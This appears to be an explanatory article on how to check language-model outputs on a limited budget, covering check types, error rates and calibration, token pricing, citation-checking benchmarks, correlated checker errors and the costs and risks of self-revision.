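# Checking AI outputs on a limited budget, and reporting what was not checked

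## What it takes to check an AI output

A language model answers a question by continuing a text. It processes the question, along with any instructions and documents supplied, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. It picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning this way before they start the answer. Training makes right answers likely, and very likely on some tasks, but nothing in the procedure guarantees them. The model produces wrong dates and invented references by the same process as correct ones, and they usually read just as well.

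People who depend on such answers therefore check them. A check (also called "verification" in the literature) is any procedure that tests whether an output is right. It takes the question and the answer, often with evidence such as a source document, and returns a verdict or a score. Depending on the result, the system releases the answer, prompts the model to try again, refers the question to a person, or withholds the answer.

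The best checks take too many resources to run on every output. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) point out that an unflagged mistake can carry into later steps, but that checking every step against an authoritative source is impractical. So most systems check some outputs thoroughly and others lightly or hardly at all.

### The kinds of check

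The cheapest checks are format rules and lookups. A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that an answer has all its required fields, that a total equals the sum of its parts, or that a cited paper's identifier leads to a real record. *COVE* (Shrivastava and Aditya, 2026) describes a system that relies on such code to test structure and consistency after a single model call. These checks cost very little, so they can run every time, and an engineer can read the code to see why an output failed. However, a false answer can still follow every format rule.

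The next kind of check involves running something, such as executing a program the model wrote against a set of tests or recomputing a line of arithmetic. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) applies such checks to mathematical reasoning while the model is still writing it. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and needs no further model call. Most of the extra tokens go on the model's revisions after a check has failed. Because these checks are local, they cannot establish that a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. For example, a tax calculation can have correct arithmetic but use last year's rates. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) express the same reservation about executing code, which usually certifies a narrow aspect of an output and leaves open whether an expert would approve of the whole.

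A small trained classifier can check more outputs. Developers collect outputs, label them right or wrong, and train a model on the labels to score new ones. Some classifiers score the finished answer, while others, called process reward models, score each step of the reasoning. A small model takes little compute to run, but its scores become less reliable as new questions differ more from its training examples. Hajihashemi and Shen warn that a checker suited to easy questions may become overconfident as the questions get harder.

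A language model can also act as a judge, using the question, the answer and grading instructions to write a verdict. It can grade almost anything that someone can describe in words, which no format rule can do. According to Shrivastava and Aditya, this flexibility comes with less transparency and longer waits. A judge without a source document relies only on its training, so its verdict is closer to an opinion on plausibility than a comparison with the facts. A related method, self-consistency, has the original model answer the same question several times and takes the majority answer. Each extra sample costs about as much as the first, and if the model misunderstands the question in the same way each time, its answers can agree and still be wrong.

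Searching for evidence claim by claim is more thorough. The checker splits the answer into separate claims, looks for sources on each, and compares the claim with those sources. The work grows with the number of claims, so an answer with ten claims may need ten searches and ten comparisons.

Human review comes last. An expert goes through the output line by line or, where the subject allows, tries it out in the real world. Kiyani and colleagues stress that people bring context and preferences that a written prompt may not capture. Automated checks often lead to human review anyway. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared how well a database lookup, single model calls and models with search tools catch fabricated citations. They concluded that a person still has to check every flag, so false alarms also take up reviewers' time.

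This order of cost doesn't always hold. A long test suite can cost more than a call to a judge, and much depends on how hard checking is compared with solving. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) has two examples from biology. A checker can go through a proposed reverse complement (the sequence on the opposite strand of a piece of DNA) position by position. A proposed open reading frame (a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein) may pass several quick tests and fail only under a longer scan. The models almost never produced a correct reading frame themselves, but several could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones. The paper also distinguishes three kinds of checking: a quick local test, a full recomputation and a superficial judgement of plausibility. Each supplies a different kind of evidence, and a reader who sees only "verified" can't tell which one was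 done.

### Errors and scores

Two categories of check are enough for deciding how to divide a budget. A cheap check is fast but fallible and gives a score; Kiyani and colleagues call it weak verification. A strong check is slow or expensive, such as having an expert review the output or solving the problem again in full. The system treats the strong check's result as decisive and measures everything else against it, although experts make mistakes too.

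A check can fail in two directions. A false accept is a wrong output that the check lets through, and a false reject is a right output that it turns away. The corresponding rates are:

false-accept rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

false-reject rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Kiyani and colleagues use these definitions, as do Hajihashemi and Shen. The denominators are easy to get wrong. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted. Readers usually want a different figure, the share of released outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model errs. An output sent to the strong check counts as neither kind of error, so Kiyani and colleagues also track how often the strong check is used.

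These quantities trade off against each other. Suppose a system accepts every output that scores above a threshold and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Sending doubtful cases to the strong check can reduce both, but requires more strong checks. A later section discusses where to set the thresholds. According to Kiyani and colleagues, false rejects and strong checks burden the system with delay and computing costs, whereas false accepts reach users and erode their trust.

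Whether a score can carry such decisions depends first on calibration. A check is calibrated if outputs that score 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, outputs that score 0.6 about 60% of the time, and so on. Formally, for every score *p*,

Pr(output is right | score = *p*) = *p*.

The way to find out is to gather outputs with similar scores, run the strong check on them and count.

Calibration alone is of little use. If a model is right 90% of the time, a check that gives every output a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A useful check also needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which is how often its scores come close to 0 or 1. A sharp, calibrated check can decide many cases by itself, but if most of its scores are near the middle, most cases still have to go to the strong check.

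### Prices, limits and waiting

AI companies bill for text by the token, with one rate for what goes into the model and a higher one for what comes out. OpenAI gives the formula, which apart from discounts for repeated text and fees for tools is:

charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

The table below gives standard rates for early December 2026 from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. At the bottom of the range, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same rates.

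| Model | Company | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Google Cloud | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
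| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google Cloud | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (shorter prompts) | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The highest price is 80 times the lowest. If a judge reads 4,000 tokens (a question, an answer and one ordinary web page) and writes a 500-token verdict, the check costs $0.00065 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.052 on Fable 5.2. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict costs more, since Google Cloud, for example, bills reasoning at the output rate. Repeated text costs less. A checker that sends the same grading instructions every time can have them stored, and Anthropic then charges $0.20 per million tokens to read them back on Fable 5.2.

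Per-token prices are a rough guide for comparing models, because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens than their predecessors for the same text. Comparing the cost of running the same check on each model is safer.

Reading the evidence for an answer often costs more than the answer itself. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper at about 125,000. Reading that paper once costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2 and about 6 cents on Haiku 5.5, where the rate is five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, is a million tokens for most of Anthropic's recent models. Eight such papers would fill it. Even below that limit, long prompts can raise the price. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*,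 the input rate for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, doubles for the whole request when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

Tools add their own fees. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results, so checking ten claims with one search each costs 10 cents plus tokens. Google Cloud charges $14 per thousand queries after the first 5,000 in a month. Running code is cheap by comparison. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month and then charges 5 cents an hour.

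Checking is limited by time as well as money. A check that must finish before a customer gets a reply adds directly to latency, the time between a request and the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that delivers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price, while work that can wait for batch processing costs half. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight. Only checks that can wait, such as a nightly review of the previous day's answers, can use these discounts.

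Rate limits cap how much a customer may send in a given period, regardless of how much the customer is willing to pay. UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a service that reviews 1,000 pieces of code a day at 30,000 input tokens each, under a limit of two million input tokens a minute. The service can review about 67 pieces a minute under that limit, so the day's work takes at least 15 minutes, and adding parallel workers would only make it hit the limit sooner.

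Reviewer hours are the hardest resource to increase. An organisation can raise its rate limit by moving to a higher tier, but it cannot make an expert work much faster.

### A running example

The calculations from here on use one example with invented figures. A service gives 1,000 answers a day, and 100 of them are wrong.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cheap check | $0.002 and 1 second per answer |
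| Strong check | $0.20 and 60 seconds per answer |
| Human review | 10 minutes per answer |
| Releasing a wrong answer | $5 loss |
| Withholding a right answer | $1 loss |

The two prices are realistic for late 2026. A judge that reads 19,000 tokens and writes 200 costs $0.002 on Haiku 5.5. A judge that reads the same 19,000 tokens and writes 1,200 tokens of reasoning and verdict costs $0.20 on Fable 5.2. The example also assumes that the strong check never errs. Every real check sometimes does, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

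The cheap check gives calibrated scores, and these sort the day's answers into three groups.

| Group | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 700 | 693 | 7 | 99% |
| Middle score | 280 | 205 | 75 | about 73% |
| Low score | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

To illustrate the definitions, suppose the service releases the high group and withholds the low group based on the cheap check alone, and sends the middle group to the strong check. It then accepts 7 of the 100 wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 7%, although only 1% of the answers in the high group are wrong. It rejects 2 of the 900 right answers, a false-reject rate of about 0.2%.

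With no checks, the service would release 100 wrong answers and lose $500 a day. Running the cheap check on everything costs $2. Running the strong check on everything costs $200 and would catch every error, so in money alone it is better than not checking. But it also takes 60,000 seconds of processing, nearly 17 hours if the checks run one after another, and each customer waits an extra minute even if the checks run in parallel. Human review of everything takes 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. Of the 100 errors, 75 are in the middle group, where the cheap check's score is least informative.

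## Measuring what each check costs and what it catches

The running example assumes that the cheap check's error rates are known. A real service has to measure a check's error rates on its own outputs, along with the check's price and waiting time, before relying on it.

### Labelling a sample

A developer draws outputs at random, and experts mark each one right or wrong. The developer then runs the check on the same outputs, with the prompt, model and evidence it will have in live use, and counts the false accepts and false rejects. The sample has to include outputs that the check passes, because reviewing only the flagged ones shows how many flags are correct but not how many errors the check missed. Kim and colleagues give the example of an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, whose validation, in the auditors' words, "estimates precision but not recall".

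A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a check's catch rate, mainly because it contains few wrong outputs. If a developer labels 200 answers from the running example, about 20 will be wrong. A check that flags 18 of them has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If the check also wrongly flags 9 of the 180 right answers, its false-reject rate is 5%, with a narrower interval of about 3% to 9%. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations that use a language model as a judge typically give a single figure with no interval.

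Labels also take a lot of time to produce. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours for 2,458 yes-or-no labels, or roughly 12 minutes each. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them before settling the rest. When careful people disagree on about a tenth of the items, a difference of one or two percentage points between two checks means little.

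An overall average can hide where a check fails. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited simple programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference answer. One program rejected 35.1% of correct answers that wrote a square root in an equivalent form, but 4.4% of those that differed in spacing. Another rejected 0.2% of the square-root answers and 37.2% of the spacing ones. The better program therefore depends on how the model tends to write its answers. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model's outputs hold for another's.

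The same test run measures both price and latency. The developer should record the median time and the time that the slowest tenth of checks exceed, because the two can differ widely. When Kim and colleagues timed the model Llama 4 Maverick, half its checks finished within 4.5 seconds, but one in ten took about 20 seconds or more. They attribute most such delays to retries and queues at the provider.

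### Why rare errors make alarms less reliable

Suppose a new check catches 90% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. How far a user can trust its flags depends on what share of all outputs are wrong.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Right outputs flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 67% | about 15% |
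| Share of passed outputs that are wrong | about 1.2% | about 0.1% |

The check is identical in both columns. When errors are rare, there are few to catch, while the right outputs still produce a steady supply of false alarms. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs caught and *f* the false-reject rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *wc* ÷ (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

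The same rule is easier to use as odds. The odds that an alarm is right equal the odds that a given output is wrong, multiplied by *c* ÷ *f*. Here *c* ÷ *f* is 18, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. Of two checks, the one with the higher *c* ÷ *f* therefore raises the more trustworthy alarms, whatever the share of errors.

In the running example, releasing a wrong answer loses $5 and withholding a right one loses $1. If the service withheld every answer this check flagged, then with 100 errors it would avoid $450 in losses from wrong answers and lose $45 by withholding right ones. With 10 errors it would avoid $45 and lose $49.50, so it would do slightly better without the check. If people instead reviewed every flagged answer, at 10 minutes each, they would spend 15 minutes per error found with 100 errors and 65 minutes with 10.

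When the machine learning conference ICLR (2026) screened submissions for invented references, its automated checker had a significant false-positive rate. For example, it would flag a real paper with a foreign title if the submission's authors had translated that title into English. At least three people reviewed each submission with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected only submissions with confirmed invented references, and they offered an appeal.

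### Checking citations with programs, models and agents

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, HALLMARK, for this task. It contains 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 of them real records from machine learning conferences. The team made most of the false entries by altering real ones or having a language model invent them, and took 108 from documented incidents. The 14 types of error range from an identifier that leads nowhere to a title with one wrong word. The benchmark tests only whether the bibliographic details are right, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

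The table compares a lookup of each paper's DOI (a permanent identifier), single calls to language models, and agents that could make up to five database lookups per entry. It also includes bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that compares entries with several databases. The dollar figures are estimates from list prices, and some timings come from a different part of the benchmark. The last column is for a case where 2% of citations are false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. The two agents' figures in that column follow from the formula above.

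| Check | False citations caught | Real citations flagged | Median time | Slowest tenth take at least | Cost per 1,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | not available | not available | $0 | 9.4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | not available | not available | about $0 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.1 s | 1.5 s | at least $0.38 | 9.3% |
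| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 s | 2.7 s | $1.55 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 7.3 s | 9.2 s | $3.00 | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | $5.00 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 agent with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 9.2 s | 19.3 s | $5.61 | 4.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 agent with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 9.6 s | 14.1 s | $13.25 | 4.5% |

The agents catch the most false citations, but they also flag nearly half of the real ones. They tend to flag a citation as soon as one database has no record of the paper, and every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues reproduced the effect with a simple program that used no language model. When the program flagged every entry missing from at least one of three databases, it wrongly flagged 72.9% of real citations. When it flagged only entries missing from all three, that figure fell to 4.9%, but the share of false citations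 caught fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because a real paper cited with wrong details still turns up in a search. The bibtex-updater program avoids this problem by also looking for details that contradict the record.

Reviewers' time matters more here than the model's price. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false and a person needs two minutes to examine each alarm. Opus 4.7 costs $5 and raises about 169 alarms, 18 of them correct, which take more than five and a half hours to review. The bibtex-updater program raises about 66 alarms, 16 of them correct, which take a little over two hours. The GPT-5.1 agent finds 19 of the 20 false citations, but its alarms take more than 16 hours to review.

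Paying for a model makes more sense when many citations are likely to be false, as in a queue of suspicious papers. If 30% are false, nearly 72% of Opus 4.7's alarms are correct. Paying for a model also makes sense when a missed fabrication does far more harm than a false alarm, or when people will review everything anyway. When false citations are rare and reviewers are short of time, Kim and colleagues recommend a check with few false alarms.

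Combining the program with a Sonnet 4.6 agent worked best. The program settled 882 of 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to the agent. Together they caught 99.0% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of real ones, counting any entry still unsettled as flagged. These results are an upper bound on performance, because the same team developed the program alongside the benchmark. On 341 citations that ChatGPT had produced and other researchers had checked by hand, the program alone caught 92.9% and wrongly flagged 7.6%. An agent that combined GPT-5.1 with the program wrongly flagged only 4.5% there, compared with 47.0% on the main benchmark. So agents don't always over-flag, and much of the difference seems to come from how well the databases cover the papers.

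All of these rates can change for the same model. Rewording the prompt moved false-reject rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real citations. A service needs to repeat the measurement when the prompt, the model or the type of output changes, and occasionally when nothing seems to have changed.

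### Judging many criteria in one call

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. A judge can check one criterion per call or the whole list in one call. With one criterion per call, it rereads the output each time. For a 19,000-token document and 50 criteria, that comes to 950,000 input tokens, or $7.60 on Fable 5.2 at the price given earlier. Checking the whole list in one call costs about 15 cents for input.

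Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, compared judging a task's criteria in separate calls with judging them all in one call, using 40 legal tasks with 2,348 criteria. With the same model, the single call cost about a tenth as much, but agreement with the reference verdicts fell for every model they tried. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, the false-pass rate (how often it passed criteria that the reference judge failed) rose from 10.7% with separate calls to 15.6% with one. A stricter prompt lowered these rates to 9.5% and 14.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far too lenient either way, with false-pass rates of 48.4% for separate calls and 34.7% for one.

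LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, ran this test with Harvey, a legal AI company. The reference verdicts came from Claude Opus 4.7 judging one criterion at a time, not from lawyers. A "false pass" therefore means a disagreement with Opus, and some of these may be Opus's mistakes. GPT-5.5, another leading model at the time, agreed with Opus on only 95.7% of criteria.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy against human labels and found that the effect of putting several criteria in one call depended on the length of the output. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes for the better. On records of coding agents' work, averaging about 49,000 tokens, all six models they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The evidence in those records is scattered among edits,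 failed attempts and repairs, and the judge has to find the relevant parts for each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy in seven of eight settings. Its smaller judge also became more likely to mark a criterion as met, which means more false accepts.

Separate calls cost less if the provider stores the document after the first one. In the example, the other 49 calls can then read it back at Anthropic's reduced rate, which cuts the input cost from $7.60 to about 34 cents, before any storage fee. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) likewise found that separate calls raised the cost far less than the number of requests would suggest. When this option is available, the case for one large call is weak for long documents.

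### Larger judges, repeated votes and several roles

A more expensive check is not always better. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of spending more on the same check in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They took 300 claims from professional fact-checks and prepared a packet of evidence for each, usually eight passages. Some passages contained the fact-checkers' own evidence, and others came from unrelated claims. Every procedure used only this packet to choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. Always giving the same verdict would have scored 35%.

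The basic check was one call to a model with 9 billion (9B) parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The alternatives were a 27B model from the same family, a majority vote over five calls to the 9B model with the passages in a different order each time, and a multi-role procedure called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the packet. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it. Code derives the verdict from the remaining quotations, and the Tribunal abstains if none remain.

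| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it reached a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The 27B judge did worse than the smaller judge mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims against 93. When it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the smaller judge. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger one declined to decide. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the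 larger judge arguably followed it more closely.

This result doesn't show that large models are worse judges in general, because the team developed the prompt on the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off their written reasoning. A prompt written for the 27B model might have closed the gap. But a service that switched to the larger model without measuring it would have had slower checks and a lower score. Peng and colleagues also found that leading models differ in strictness, and that the same model can be strict on coding work and lenient on research reports.

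The vote used about five times as many tokens and produced ten more correct verdicts, an improvement of 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 6.7). Voting averages out chance variation, such as the effect of passage order. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came within three to five votes.

The Tribunal abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, and the single judge had been right on 63 of those. When the Tribunal did decide, 78% of its verdicts were correct, close to the judge's 75%. The scoring put it at some disadvantage because 45 of the claims had conflicting evidence, a verdict its rules almost never allowed. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the judge's otherwise, worked about as well as the vote.

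Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only passages about other claims, so a careful checker should decline almost every time. The 9B judge still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, the 27B judge on 21, and the Tribunal on 38 (25 with a 27B auditor). Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the fact-checkers' label. Some of the passages may have been relevant after all, and the models may have learned the facts in training, so not every such verdict was unfounded, but some clearly were. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the Tribunal quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365 and declared the claim refuted. The code's test passed the quotation because it was real.

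Any developer can run this test by removing the evidence and repeating the check. If the verdicts barely change, they depend little on the evidence.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only when it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose one check accepts a share *p*₁ of wrong outputs and another accepts a share *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

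*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. If the checks accept 10% and 5% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, *ρ* is zero and only 0.5% get past both. If the better check's mistakes all fall on outputs that the other check also accepts, 5% get past, and the second check has added nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of models. At that level about 2.1% get past both, four times as many as independence would suggest.

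Models make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and often share a design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. The overlap is worst when a model checks its own answer, because the gap in knowledge or habit of reasoning that caused the mistake is still there. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that better problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. The newer models in the study gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably in part because they already did so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family.

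In Lu and colleagues' tests, the largest gains came from a checker of a different family, but other results are less encouraging. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their 27B judge and a 31B judge from another developer were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115. The 27B and 9B judges, which are from the same family, gave the same wrong verdict on 65 of the 88 claims they both got wrong.

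Lu and colleagues had models grade solutions that other models had written, so a checker could favour reasoning that resembled its own. The other two studies had models judge ready-made claims. A service that checks its own model's answers is closer to the first case, so a checker from a different model family is a sensible default, though it may still make the same mistakes.

Judges that differ greatly in price or design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but in most comparisons they were not significantly more accurate. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had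 been independent. Passing the cases Jev was unsure about to an ordinary judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

A developer can measure directly whether a second check is worth its price by running both checks on the labelled sample and counting the wrong outputs that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that needs no labels. The developer gives both checkers a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they share at least one mistake. The test gives only a minimum count of shared mistakes, because two checkers that both accept the false statement and reject the true one look the same as two that are right.

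## Deciding between checking an answer and working longer on it

A developer can spend tokens on checking a model's answer or on producing a better one, either by letting the model reason for longer or by running it several times and taking the majority answer. A check is worthwhile only if it does more good than the same tokens would do elsewhere.

Letting a model work longer means raising the limit on how many tokens it may write. Reasoning usually counts towards that limit, so a model that reaches it halfway through a calculation may give no answer. A majority vote over several attempts helps when the right answer is the most common one. Counting votes takes almost no compute, but the answers have to be easy to compare, so a program can do it for numbers but not for essays. A check can pick out a right answer that only a minority of attempts reached, or prompt the model to revise a wrong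 one.

### Counting attempts and checks together

A fair comparison adds up everything each option uses. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for a model that both solves problems and checks solutions. If it writes *S* attempts and checks each one *V* times, and a check takes *λ* times as many tokens as an attempt, then

cost = *S*(1 + *λV*),

measured in attempts. A majority vote has *V* = 0. If a check is twice as long as an attempt, eight attempts with 32 checks each cost as much as 520 attempts with no checks.

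Earlier studies compared checking with voting at equal numbers of attempts, which left out the computation used by the checks. When Singhi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, checking looked four times as efficient as voting by that measure. When they counted all the computation, checking needed eight times as much as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking needed four times as much to match voting. Checking became the better use of computation only at large budgets, after further attempts had stopped improving the vote. It helped most on hard problems.

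In the same experiments, the best number of attempts for a large budget grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per attempt grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer would make about 3.7 times as many attempts and check each one about 2.5 times as many times.

These exponents don't carry over to every task. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) turned them into a fixed rule, which goes beyond what Singhi and colleagues had claimed. The rule came within 0.1 points of the best choice on one set of maths problems, but lost 1.2 points on graduate-level science questions. It lost 12 points on another maths set because it always used the strongest model, and some budgets were too small for even one attempt with that model. Every simple rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at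 least one setting. Using a small labelled pilot to choose, usually with 32 attempts per question, stayed within about 0.8 points of the best choice.

The value of extra checks varied because checkers share mistakes, as the previous section explained. Using nine judge calls instead of one added as much as 4.8 points on the science questions but almost nothing on the maths questions, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

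Shared difficulty also limits a common design in which the system keeps trying until an answer passes the check. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. According to Iyengar, the chance of ending with a right answer after at most *N* attempts is

(*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a system retries when an answer fails. If the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the system returns a right answer that passes 28.5% of the time with one attempt and 71% of the time with up to five. If the model never gets the question right, a wrong answer passes 10% of the time with one attempt and 41% of the time with up to five. Retrying therefore weakens the check on the questions where it matters most, so a system needs a limit on retries.

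### When a second pass spoils a right answer

A check that only judges an answer does not change it. Many systems also ask the model to review and revise its work. This revision can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is called a harmful flip.

Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

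change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that revision raises accuracy only if *p* is below *r* ÷ (*r* + *h*), where *p* is the share of answers that are right before revision, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. In the running example, 900 of 1,000 answers are right, so *r* must be more than nine times *h* for revision to help. If revision repairs 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 4% of the right ones, it gains 30 right answers and loses 36.

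Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open models that revised their answers without new evidence. Revision spoiled 19.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers on grade-school word problems, but its accuracy still rose from 17% to 43% because it had few right answers to lose. At the same rates, a model that started above 65% would have become less accurate. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings. Wording that pressed the models harder to change their answers led to more additional spoiled answers than repairs.

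Rates of harmful flips (right answers changed to wrong ones) can have different denominators. In Zhang, harmful flips were 19.1% of the answers that were right at first, or 3.3% of all questions.

Some results are more favourable to revision. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction raised average accuracy on every benchmark it used, even though it changed correct answers to wrong ones on up to 13.25% of questions in the harder benchmarks. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent attempts with attempts that built on earlier ones, using equal numbers of tokens. Building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations.

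However, gains in small models may not carry over to large ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fix a larger share of their own mistakes than stronger ones do, perhaps because those mistakes are shallower. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes most apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters to a change in format that let the grading program read the second answer when it couldn't read the first. Clearer formatting instructions might fix that without a second pass.

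### A second pass or a longer first attempt

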